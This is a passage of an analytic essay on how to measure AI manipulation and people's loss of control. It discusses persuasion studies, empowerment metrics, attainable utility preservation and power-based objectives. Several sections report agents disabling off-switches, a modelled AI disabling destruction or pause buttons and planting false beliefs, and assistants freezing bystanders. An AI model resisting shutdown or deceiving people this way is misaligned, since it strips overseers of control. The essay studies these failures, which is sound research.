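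Because that combination also produced far more claims, a participant would have heard roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 5 and 1 for an average participant. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether either participant ended up better informed. The experiments measured agreement with political positions, which aren't true or false in the way factual claims are. A quiz before and after each conversation would show what people had learned, but choosing the questions would mean deciding how much weight to give each belief.

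The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. A rule against false statements could therefore make people better informed but leave a persuasive system with most of its influence. These results fit well with Stuart Armstrong's warning that a manipulator needn't say anything false.

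Persuasive information can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show that true beliefs last longer than opinions.

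An accuracy score works well on these conversations. It counts the chatbot's effect as an improvement without requiring anyone to decide what is good for the participants. The chatbot would fail a test for intent, as a good teacher would. It would also fail a test that took people's original beliefs as the baseline and counted any change as harm. Carroll and colleagues reject that baseline because people often change for the better, for instance when a news service keeps them informed. The accuracy score works here because people can establish whether the claims are true without relying on the chatbot, and because only one belief is at stake, so nobody has to weigh it against others.

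Sharma and colleagues also relied on settled facts when they counted conversations in which Claude confirmed users' delusions. That isn't possible when the facts are in dispute. If the company that trains the chatbot also decides which theories are false, and it wrongly rejects a true one, then talking users out of that theory will count as correcting them.

### What a group can know

Measuring each person's accuracy can miss damage to a group, because the group's majority vote can become less accurate even as every member becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 townspeople vote on whether a dam is safe, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose everyone votes as the same AI system advises, and that system is right 80% of the time. Each voter is more accurate than before, but the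 majority is right only 80% of the time, because all the voters make the same mistakes.

Estimates of quantities follow an exact formula:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose a bridge will cost £40 million. Half the council guesses £30 million and the other half £50 million, so each member is wrong by £10 million but their average is right. An AI system then persuades them all that the cost is £45 million. Each member's error falls to £5 million, but the average is now wrong by £5 million too. Scoring each member separately captures the improvement but misses the loss of variance between their guesses.

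Both examples exaggerate the loss, because people who read the same newspapers already make many of the same mistakes. The less independent they already were, the more a shared and accurate adviser helps them. A designer could measure this independence, and could protect variety of opinion without knowing which opinions anyone prefers. But more variety isn't always better, since adding councillors who expect the bridge to cost nothing would also increase the variance. The designer would also have to decide which questions people settle together, because shared advice can hurt a town that votes on a dam without doing the same damage when each resident chooses his own doctor.

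Misplaced trust is another kind of damage that can't be detected from people's current beliefs. Suppose two neighbours get their news from the same reliable AI system and hold the same accurate beliefs. One occasionally checks what it tells her, while the other has forgotten how. They would score the same for accuracy until the system started making mistakes or its owner decided to mislead people. A researcher could find the difference earlier only by giving both neighbours some false answers and seeing who noticed. Many people might fail this test, since participants in the contest with debaters were poor at sensing false claims.

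People can also trust too little. Starace and colleagues warn that large-scale deception could gradually destroy public trust in institutions and sources of information. If most advisers made up plans for motorways, Ana would sensibly ignore them all. She would hold no false belief about her street, but an honest adviser could no longer warn her if the city really planned to build a motorway there.

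Akbulut and colleagues suggest that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but here the measured harms would add up to zero. Each liar leaves Ana's beliefs unchanged, so each conversation counts as zero harm compared with silence. The loss appears only when her society is compared with one where people can believe their advisers, and someone would have to decide how honest those advisers are.

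## Measuring loss of control

People can lose control of their lives even when their beliefs are accurate. A designer could try to measure that loss by what people can still bring about, whatever they want. Suppose Ana can keep her house, let it to tenants, sell it and rent nearby, or sell it and move to her daughter's town. If an AI system takes away three of these options, she has less control over where she lives, and the designer can tell this without knowing which option she prefers.

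### Control in bits

Researchers call the standard measure "empowerment". Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, who defined it as a channel capacity. Engineers rate a telephone line by how much information it can carry from one end to the other. Empowerment treats the world as such a line, with a person's actions at one end and later states of the world at the other:

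empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A ; S′)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and I(A ; S′) is the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) the person could use to choose her action. If each of *k* actions reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is log₂ *k*.

| Situation | Outcomes that can still occur | Ana's empowerment |
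|---|---|---|
| Ana decides | 4 | 2 bits |
| An AI ignores half of her instructions and picks at random instead | 4 | 0.45 bits |
| An AI decides for her | 1 | 0 bits |
| An AI changes what she wants | 4 | 2 bits |

Simply counting the possible outcomes would miss the change in the second row, where all four can still occur but Ana has much less influence over which one does. In the third row she has no influence, even if the AI happens to choose what she would have chosen herself.

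The last row is the problem because the formula considers every way Ana might act, regardless of how she is now inclined to act. The measure therefore needs no information about her preferences, but it also can't detect a change in them. The adviser who lies to her leaves her with the same four options as the one who explains well.

One could use Ana's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, known as "effective empowerment". If Ana is equally likely to choose any of the four options, she has 2 bits of it. Once she has firmly decided to sell and move, she has none, because her choice is already certain and the outcome adds no information about it. But the result is zero whether she decided because of a lie, because of a good explanation or after thinking it over alone. The measure treats any firm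 decision as a loss of control, so it doesn't help to identify manipulation.

Jacob Cannell, who has argued for empowerment as a goal for AI systems, acknowledges that human desires can be changed, but expects that powerful AI systems will have to overcome this kind of problem anyway. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, takes him to mean that an AI system will learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the same protection to people. Byrnes doubts that this would work. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will resist any change to that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, and they welcome some influences and resent others. A system with a fixed goal would have no experience of telling welcome influences from unwelcome ones.

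### Penalising changes in the AI's abilities

The formula for empowerment works for any agent, so it matters whose actions go into it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) trained AI agents to increase their own empowerment by moving to states from which they could use many different skills. The agents learned to gather resources and survive, and in the game Crafter they built a house. An AI system that gathered resources in a world it shared with people might leave fewer for them.

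Attainable utility preservation is a method for discouraging an AI system from changing its own abilities much in either direction. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed it for cases in which designers give a system the wrong goal and correct it later. A factory robot that has already broken the machines can't do the corrected job either. The designer therefore adds a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the correct one, and penalises actions that change how well the robot could achieve them:

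penalty = sum over *i* of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

adjusted reward = reward for the task − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could do on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as best it could. The scale is the sum of these values if the robot does nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the robot could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and smashing a machine would reduce one of those scores to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 30, so with λ = 1 the robot's reward falls by 0.2.

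The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that avoids shutdown by hiding from its operators keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing. This counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would permit it. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that moment. Using the world's starting state as the baseline would penalise the robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline were instead a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed without it.

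Turner and colleagues ran five tests in small grids, and the full method passed them all. An ordinary agent failed three by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch. The auxiliary goals were generated at random, and a simpler version of the method needed as few as five of them.

But the penalty measures what the AI can do, which may differ sharply from what Ana can do. Suppose an AI system already has the legal authority to manage her house. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the system can keep that authority indefinitely. Handing it back would reduce what the system can achieve, so the formula would discourage that too, just as it discourages taking control of her affairs in the first place.

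*Be Considerate* (2021) suggests making an agent consider how its actions affect what other agents can do. This would account for Ana's abilities, but not her wishes. Byrnes thinks neither attainable utility preservation nor a more general penalty on large effects distinguishes counsel from manipulation. Both counsel and manipulation can have large effects by changing someone's goals, and measures of ability assume that people freely choose how to use their abilities.

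### Armstrong and Turner on auxiliary goals

Random goals worked in small grids, but there is no limit to the goals a designer could write down for the real world. Stuart Armstrong and Alexander Turner have argued over whether anyone can choose a suitable set of goals without already knowing what people value.

Armstrong thinks it is impossible to build an AI system that has little impact and still does something useful without giving it information about human values. For any useful action, such as repainting Ana's fence, one can define a goal for which that action is the worst and most consequential thing the system could do. The action has low impact only if the designer leaves such goals out. Armstrong admits this example is contrived, but says similar problems come up all the time in research on low impact.

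Turner replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that friendly behaviour is impossible. For any friendly action, one can define a goal for which it is the worst possible action. The designer chooses the auxiliary goals and can ignore contrived ones. Turner suggested that a single auxiliary goal, remaining switched on, might be enough, apart from some open questions.

Armstrong accepted that friendliness means friendliness to people, and said this was his point. In his experience, one needs human values to call some goals "reasonable" and others contrived. Turner answered that an extremely broad set of goals would be enough, including ones nobody cares about, such as seeing as many blue pixels as possible. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running and has resources, and pursuing one goal uses up time and resources that could have served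 another. An action that greatly changes a system's power therefore affects its ability to achieve nearly all goals.

The experiments support Turner, at least on power. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate and the person, which would be unlikely if most goals had nothing in common. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to a larger game called SafeLife, and *Be Considerate* reports that it worked well there with just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network had generated.

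Armstrong's point is stronger when something matters to people but gives an AI system no power. If a system covers Ana's garden with gravel, it can still remain switched on and see as many blue pixels as before. If its model of the world is detailed, a random goal might involve her roses, but averaging over a great many goals would make the penalty for burying them tiny. The designer could give the garden more weight only by knowing that it matters to her. If the model doesn't include the garden, no goal can refer to it. A broad set of goals may therefore work well for detecting a system that is seizing power, which is what Turner most needs, but not for detecting most of the other harm it might cause.

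The designer must also decide how much useful work to give up for caution. In the original grids, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing the task ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which adapts the method to help people supervise AI systems, notes that the original version has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often a system will violate the designer's safety target.

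### Which options count

Measuring people's loss of control, rather than machines', raises a similar dispute over which options to count. Sailors used to find their way by the stars, and most now use GPS. Sharma and colleagues give this as an example of losing a skill without being disempowered, since people can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. Counting outcomes leads to the same conclusion, because a sailor with GPS can reach the same harbours as before, and can do so under cloud. But if the modeller lists "reaching harbour by the stars" as a separate outcome, the sailor has lost something, as some sailors would say they had.

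The measured loss of control can depend more on how finely the modeller divides the options than on what happens to the person. Suppose Ana could paint her house in any of 13 colours, and the modeller counts each as a different way of keeping it. Together with letting it and the two ways of selling, she has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. If an AI system then prevents her from ever letting the house or moving, she still has 13 outcomes, or 3.7 bits. With the original list of four outcomes, the same interference would have reduced her from 2 bits to 0.

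Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem. They define a person's power by the goals she could attain. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that she would attain it if she had that goal, reduced somewhat for delay. Then:

power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can choose among *k* certain outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, as before. The square makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different results is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

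This version also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose Ana is about twenty times as likely to pick the option she is looking for as any other single option. Her power is then greatest with a menu of 19 options, because with a longer one she too often ends up with something she didn't want. Channel capacity, by contrast, would keep rising as the menu grew. The drawback is that the AI needs a model of how Ana behaves given each goal, though it doesn't need to know which goals she actually has.

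But someone still has to list the goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others, and that people could exploit this. They suggest instead treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal. This removes the separate list, but the 13 colours would still count if the model included them. Turner and colleagues similarly object that ordinary empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes the actions.

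The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, deals with the colours directly. It counts the things that people can do or be and have reason to value. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give it a mathematical form:

b = f(x ; s, c)

Here *x* stands for the resources a person has, *s* for the conditions of her society, *c* for her own characteristics, and *f* for the way she uses the resources. The result, *b*, describes what she manages to do and be. Her freedom is the set of results she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them. A two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but may stop doing so as she gets older, even though her resources have not changed.

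London and Heidari also deny that a single scale can measure everything in a life. In their view, people are entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas, so no number of paint colours could make up for losing one's shelter. This seems much closer to what people mean by control over their lives than a count of states. It also explains the disagreement about navigating by the stars, which most travellers have little reason to do but which may be central to the life of someone who loves old ships.

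However, "reason to value" is a large value input, because someone has to decide which variables to protect and where to set the minimum in each area. Heitzig and Potham avoid the approach because an AI would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and because it is difficult to draw up a list of basic capabilities. London and Heidari wrote their criteria to help designers and ethicists discuss a system before building it, and don't intend the criteria to be automated.

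Letting each person decide what she has reason to value would bring back the problem of manipulation. An adviser could convince Ana that gardening is undignified at her age and then take away her garden, and she would have lost nothing on her new list. If the list instead contains what she has reason to value regardless of what she now thinks, someone else must judge her reasons. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which an AI learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. As the AI learns more, it can better ignore the 13 colours, but its measure also depends more on wishes it may have influenced.

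An option can also depend on someone else's continued cooperation. The widower whose son runs his bank accounts can still get any bill paid by asking, so he seems to have lost no options. His loss appears only in a model where the son might refuse, just as the GPS user's loss appears only in a model where the satellites might fail. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest making an AI assume that, with some small probability, it will break down or even start working to reduce people's power. The AI would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it. The strength of that reason depends on the probability, which the designer has to choose.

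### One person's gain and another's loss

The calculation so far includes only Ana. Yang and colleagues tested how an AI assistant that serves one person affects others. They placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which it was lower with the trained assistant.

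| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 random layouts. No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander, but some blocked him by standing on his goal or in a narrow passage. Yang and colleagues suggest that, in the last row, the assistants that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to freeze him. Those that increased the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less to gain from stopping him.

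In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box that trapped him. If Yang and colleagues had instead used a baseline assistant that did nothing, he would have lost nothing. As with the adviser who says nothing to Ana, whether there was a duty to help depends on the baseline.

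One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The worlds were tiny, the measure covered only three steps ahead, and the bystander never adapted, so the percentages are weak evidence about real assistants. The experiments still show that an assistant serving only its user can take control away from someone else.

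A plain sum also allows very unequal results. If Ana and her neighbour Ben have four options each, they have 4 bits between them. If Ana has one option and Ben has 16, they still have 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to people with little power:

total power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

With ξ = 1, each person with *k* certain options adds 1/*k* to the sum in brackets, and a smaller sum is better.

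| Ana's options | Ben's options | Plain sum of bits | Sum of 1/*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1.000001 |

Heitzig and Potham describe what this means in practice in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a precursor of the 2026 paper. When people have many options, an AI may take one from Ana if it gives Ben at least two, or at least five if he already had twice as many as she did. But if Ana and Ben each have only two options left, no number of extra options for Ben can justify taking one of hers.

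This protection holds only against the gains of one other person. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third neighbour have two options each, so that the sum is 1.5. If an AI takes away Ana's last choice and gives the other two almost unlimited power, the sum falls to about 1, which counts as an improvement. A larger ξ prevents this. Heitzig and Potham prove that Ana's last choice is safe against the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 people who start with two options each. To protect it against the gains of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except those with the least power.

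The designer has to choose a number between 1 and 33 to set how much one person may lose for the benefit of others. This choice ranks outcomes, and no fact about the world determines it. The designer also has to decide whom to include. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human, and over populations whose size depends on what the AI does. Their computer test didn't raise these questions, because it involved one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the AI fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go.

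### What people can only do together

Any total of individual power, however fair, can miss the control that people have as a group. If each of the 101 townspeople voting on their dam is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote changes the result about 8% of the time, so each person's vote is worth about 0.005 bits of empowerment. The votes add up to 0.46 bits, but the town as a whole has a full bit of control over the dam.

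The total stays near 0.46 bits however many people vote, so in a country with 30 million voters, each vote is worth about 0.00000002 bits. A shopper who can choose among 20 breakfast cereals gains 0.07 bits when the shop adds another. An AI system could therefore abolish elections, give everybody one more cereal to choose from, and greatly increase people's power by this measure. Their measured power could also increase in the painless version of gradual disempowerment.

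The total also doesn't compare people's power with that of AI systems. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI doing research might share everything it discovers and still gain more power than anyone else, because only it could understand some of the results. They doubt this is a problem as long as people's own power keeps growing. However, it would be a problem if people later needed to overrule the AI.

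They also mention defining a group's power by the goals its members could achieve together. This would give the town its full bit. But 101 people can form more than 10³⁰ different groups, and protecting all of them equally would be impossible, since one group's power is often the power to outvote another. A designer would have to choose which groups matter, such as electorates, parliaments or trade unions. Three more familiar kinds of power may be a better place to start.

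**Voting power** is the probability that a vote decides the result, under some assumption about how everyone else votes. It is easy to calculate from the voting rules and requires no information about what voters want. Because it depends only on those rules, it would not change if elections continued but officials did whatever an AI system recommended. Detecting that loss of control would also require measuring how much the result of the vote affects what happens next, which is channel capacity applied to the whole electorate. Even that measurement would find no loss in the country where AI advisers misled citizens until the day they voted to hand over their institutions.

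**Bargaining power** depends on what a group can gain by refusing to cooperate. This fits gradual disempowerment better, since in that scenario economies and states stop depending on human work. A strike might cost an employer £10 million a day now, but only £100,000 once AI systems can do most of the work. The workers would have the same legal rights and perhaps the same wages, but the employer would have far less reason to listen to them. Governments could estimate such costs regularly and notice the decline years before anyone went hungry. The estimate requires knowing how much each side values what it stands to lose. Money is a reasonable approximation for an employer, but a poorer one for parents who stop sending their children to school in protest.

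**The ability to reverse a decision** is the measure closest to what would make a loss of control catastrophic. Sienicki and Sienicki call it catastrophic only if people have permanently lost every realistic way of regaining control, and a society that can still undo its choices hasn't reached that point. Being able to reverse a decision also helps with the case that no count of options can handle. If Ana can cancel the sale within a month, she has time to find out that nobody is planning a motorway, and nobody has to decide whether the adviser manipulated her. If the explanation was good, she won't cancel. The right to cancel helps her little if the adviser keeps misleading her all month, so it works best when she can also hear from someone else.

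Keeping a decision reversible burdens other people. Ana's buyer, for example, can't safely give up his own flat until her month is over. Somebody therefore has to choose which decisions should stay reversible and for how long. For a few decisions, such as giving an AI system control of an army, most people would probably agree that they should be able to reverse them. Those cases require few value judgments, though it might be hard to test whether people really could reverse the decision.

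Heitzig and Potham hoped that such caution would follow from their measure of power without a separate rule, and it partly does. Their AI would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and would usually let people pause it. In a simple model where a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, asking for confirmation once raises her chance of getting what she wants, slightly discounted for the delay, from 0.89 to 0.96.

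But for most settings of the model, the AI would disable a button that destroyed it. Having the button would give people a little extra power, but pressing it would permanently remove the much greater power they get from the AI's help. The AI might even disable the pause button if it expected people to press it often. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase people's total power.

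Using the measure as a limit would avoid some of this. Heitzig and Potham suggest an AI that helps its user in the ordinary way but is not allowed to reduce people's total power in the long run. But the power to switch off an AI system would still count as only a few bits of that total. Their model also assumes that destruction is final. In reality, the makers could often rebuild a system that had been destroyed, but they might have no way to stop one that had disabled its own off-switch.

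## What over-broad prohibitions save and cost

A designer who uses a measure of power only as a limit relies on the old hope that avoiding harm takes less knowledge of people's interests than doing good. In a simple case, one can count how much less knowledge it takes.

Suppose the adviser's actions can lead Ana to eight outcomes, and the designer has no idea how she would compare them. Eight outcomes can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so learning Ana's full ranking takes log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With the ranking, the adviser can pursue the best outcome within reach. To avoid the bad outcomes, he only needs to know whether each one is acceptable, which takes 8 bits.

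The causal definition of harm falls in between. Beckers and colleagues require the actual outcome to be below the default and worse than an alternative. If the alternative was acceptable, the labels are enough to tell which is worse. If both were unacceptable, applying the definition also requires knowing their order. Ordering four unacceptable outcomes takes another log₂ 24 bits, or about 4.6, for a total of 12.6.

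| What the designer learns about Ana | 8 outcomes, 4 unacceptable | 1,000 outcomes, 500 unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 15.3 bits | 8,529 bits |
| Labels, and the order of the unacceptable outcomes | 12.6 bits | 4,767 bits |
| Labels only | 8 bits | 1,000 bits |

The saving grows with the number of outcomes. A designer could even use only the labels, because Beckers and colleagues also describe a narrower case, in which an event takes someone from the default or above to below it. But a rule against only that case would not protect the people who are already worst off. It would allow an AI system to move a man from a bad hostel to the street, if both were below the default.

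The count also assumes that the designer starts out knowing nothing about people's labels, but everyone already knows how people feel about broken bones. If 99 people in 100 would call an outcome unacceptable, learning one person's label takes only about 0.08 bits on average. Learning whether Ana would accept a sale that followed a talk about her daughter may take nearly a full bit. Labels therefore require the least information for physical harm, where people agree, and the most for harms that leave no physical trace.

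### The cost that both tasks share

Someone has to describe eight outcomes before anyone can label or rank them. In Ana's case, that means describing what she believes, what she wants and how she came to want it. If a description that a machine could check took 1,000 bits, pursuing benefit would take 1,015 bits and avoiding unacceptable outcomes 1,008, a saving of less than 1%. For a dangerous pathogen, by contrast, the description is a genetic sequence, which engineers can write down without referring to anyone's mind.

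Language models may already have done much of this work. A model that can follow the plot of *Othello* has presumably learned some workable description of what Iago does. If that description is good enough, the designer only has to supply the labels, and the saving from an over-broad prohibition matters again. But in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes expects the description to fail for systems that predict people well.

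### Five actions and three possible Anas

A designer who doesn't know Ana's values can still write rules, as long as he accepts that they will forbid too much or too little. Say the adviser could injure her, lie about the motorway, argue for a sale with selected facts, explain her situation frankly, or remind her that her house insurance runs out on Friday. The designer has three guesses about what she cares about most:

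- staying in her house, so that anything that talks her out of it is a loss;
- deciding on full information, wherever she ends up living;
- living near her daughter, in which case she doesn't mind some salesmanship as long as nobody lies to her.

A strict rule forbids whatever is harmful under any of these guesses. A lax rule forbids only what is harmful under all of them.

| Action | House first | Information first | Daughter first | Strict rule | Lax rule |
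|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Harm | Harm | Harm | Forbids | Forbids |
| Lie | Harm | Harm | Harm | Forbids | Forbids |
| Selective argument | Harm | Harm | No harm | Forbids | Allows |
| Frank explanation | Harm | No harm | No harm | Forbids | Allows |
| Reminder | No harm | No harm | No harm | Allows | Allows |

Both rules prohibit the injury and the lie, and neither requires the designer to find out which guess is right. But the strict rule also prohibits the frank explanation, which would harm only one of the three possible Anas and help the other two. The lax rule allows the selective argument, which would harm two of them.

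Both rules get worse as the designer adds guesses. If a good action has an independent 5% chance of counting as bad under each guess, the strict rule blocks it 14% of the time with three guesses and 92% with fifty. If a bad action has an independent 95% chance of counting as bad under each guess, it counts as bad under all fifty only 8% of the time, so the lax rule allows it the other 92%. Real guesses would overlap, which makes these figures too pessimistic, but both rules would still get worse with more guesses.

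Following the majority of guesses looks better, but the result depends on how the designer divides them. With three guesses, the rule would stop the selective argument, which is unacceptable under two of them, and allow the explanation, which is unacceptable under only one. If he split "house first" into separate guesses about Ana's garden, her neighbours and her memories, the explanation would be unacceptable under three of five guesses, and the rule would stop it too. To prevent this, he would have to weight each guess by how likely it is, which requires learning about Ana.

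The strict rule also depends on silence being allowed. If a fourth possible Ana would regard being left uninformed as a harm, the rule forbids both silence and the explanation, so the adviser has no permissible way to handle the sale.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan is best according to every set of values the person could come to hold. Most conversations about whether to sell a house are ambiguous in this sense. When one plan is best according to all of those sets, as with the reminder, nobody has to choose between them, so ignorance about values does little harm.

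### Penalising every change in what people value

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed something close to the strict rule. As Wilbin summarises his position in introducing an interview with him, the only safe design is a system that has no views about how the world should be, defers entirely to its human operators and willingly lets them modify it. Such deference would be worth little if the system could talk its operators into wanting something else. In 2024, Harms therefore suggested scoring an AI system's behaviour in two parts:

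score = gain in the person's power × similarity of their values to what they would have been had the AI done nothing

The similarity runs from 1 (identical) to 0 (no overlap). Harms wants to penalise only bad changes in values, but he doesn't know how to define them, so his formula penalises all changes as a stopgap. He admits that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

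The power term is more helpful to Ana than the count of her options was, because it depends on whether what happens to her reflects her values, given how she would actually behave. Suppose she is equally likely to value keeping the house or selling it, and that the outcome she values is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Her power is her average result when she acts on her own values, minus the average result she would get if someone with randomly chosen values acted for her. The

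 amount subtracted is 0.5. If she would choose correctly 80% of the time without advice, her power is 0.3. After the lie she sells the house regardless of her values, which is right half the time, so her power falls to 0. If a frank explanation lets her choose correctly 95% of the time, her power rises to 0.45.

This test distinguishes the lie from the explanation without anyone having to know which Ana is real, but the system needs a model of how people with different values would act after each conversation. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a similar, informal test. Someone who manipulates people into wanting pink ponies will make every listener want them, whereas the result of good advice depends on the listener. The test has exceptions, since an honest adviser will persuade almost everyone not to drive over a collapsed bridge.

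The problem is the similarity term, which uses the values Ana is actually likely to hold. Say there is a 10% chance that she would come to put her daughter first if the AI did nothing, and a 90% chance if it explains everything frankly. Measured by how far the two distributions overlap, the similarity is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The frank explanation raises her power by 0.15, so it scores 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. An explanation that covers the house thoroughly but never mentions her daughter might raise her power by only 0.1 but leave her values unchanged, so it would score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A penalty meant to prevent manipulation would therefore lead the AI to choose the explanation that leaves out her daughter.

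Critics also objected that if the AI has to keep Ana's values close to what they would have been without it, it can't defend her against anyone else trying to change them. Harms agreed, and added that in the extreme the AI might manipulate her on behalf of those who would otherwise have done so. He suggested comparing her values with what they would be if the AI paused for a minute. That would let it protect her when she asks, but a patient persuader would change her values very little in any one minute. Harms had already noticed that an AI could raise people's measured power by making the consequences of their wrong choices worse, and he has since warned that the whole formula is critically flawed.

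### Closed shops and suffering pigs

Byrnes objected that the stopgap was worse than Harms admitted, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there but not his values. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it needed the stories to offset some other pressure on his values. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to give the kind of AI he works on such an abstract goal.

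Harms's distinction still allows most ordinary advice. The age of the roof, the taxes and the absence of a motorway all bear on Ana's plans. The explanation about her daughter is harder to classify. It only corrected a plan if Ana had always cared most about being close to her family, but it changed her values if it made her care more about her daughter. Telling these cases apart requires a model of what she valued beforehand.

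Harms accepts this. His approach spares the designer from writing down human values in advance, but the machine still needs at least a rough understanding of them to avoid disturbing them. It doesn't have to rank them, just as a museum guard has to know which paintings belong in a room but not which are the best. Preserving someone's values therefore requires less understanding of them than pursuing the person's good does, but much more than following a rule about pathogens does.

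In response to the stopgap, another commenter proposed giving each request an allowance of influence. Someone who says "teach me about philosophy" has accepted the usual risk of changing his mind, so the AI should neither prevent this nor push harder than a typical teacher would. Harms liked the idea but worried that a propagandist could offer resources to any AI that converted its user, and that the AI might use its allowance to get them. Advisers could also raise the level of influence that counts as ordinary by pushing harder, as with Davidad's normal range.

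### A ban on persuasion and a ban on extremes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its guidelines for how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which is nearly as broad as the stopgap. It asked the assistant to "inform, not influence", but said that the model should still present the facts if they clashed with this aim. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book*, the document illustrated the rule with a chatbot that, when asked whether the Earth is flat, replies that "everyone's entitled to their own beliefs". Luiza Jarovsky, who runs an AI training company, called the rule a slippery slope towards misinformation.

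She had a point, because the default discouraged chatbots like Costello, Pennycook and Rand's, which talked people out of some of their belief in conspiracy theories, although OpenAI let developers and users override defaults. Restricting the rule to values, as Harms does in his reply, would solve the case about the shape of the Earth, which is a matter of fact. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the Spec has changed substantially since the first version.

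Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, by contrast, prohibits too little. He thinks there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that extreme manipulation is different enough for a designer to ban certain practices outright. These might include inventing facts, making threats and sending messages all through the night. Such a ban would barely restrict honest advisers, and the designer would need to know very little about anyone's interests. But like the lax rule, it would stop lies and still allow selective arguments.

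How much a ban on extremes prevents depends on what the system does next. AI safety researchers use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what happens when a system is blocked from one way of reaching its goal and takes the closest way still open. An adviser on commission who is forbidden to invent a motorway will look for true facts instead and, judging by the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, may lose few sales.

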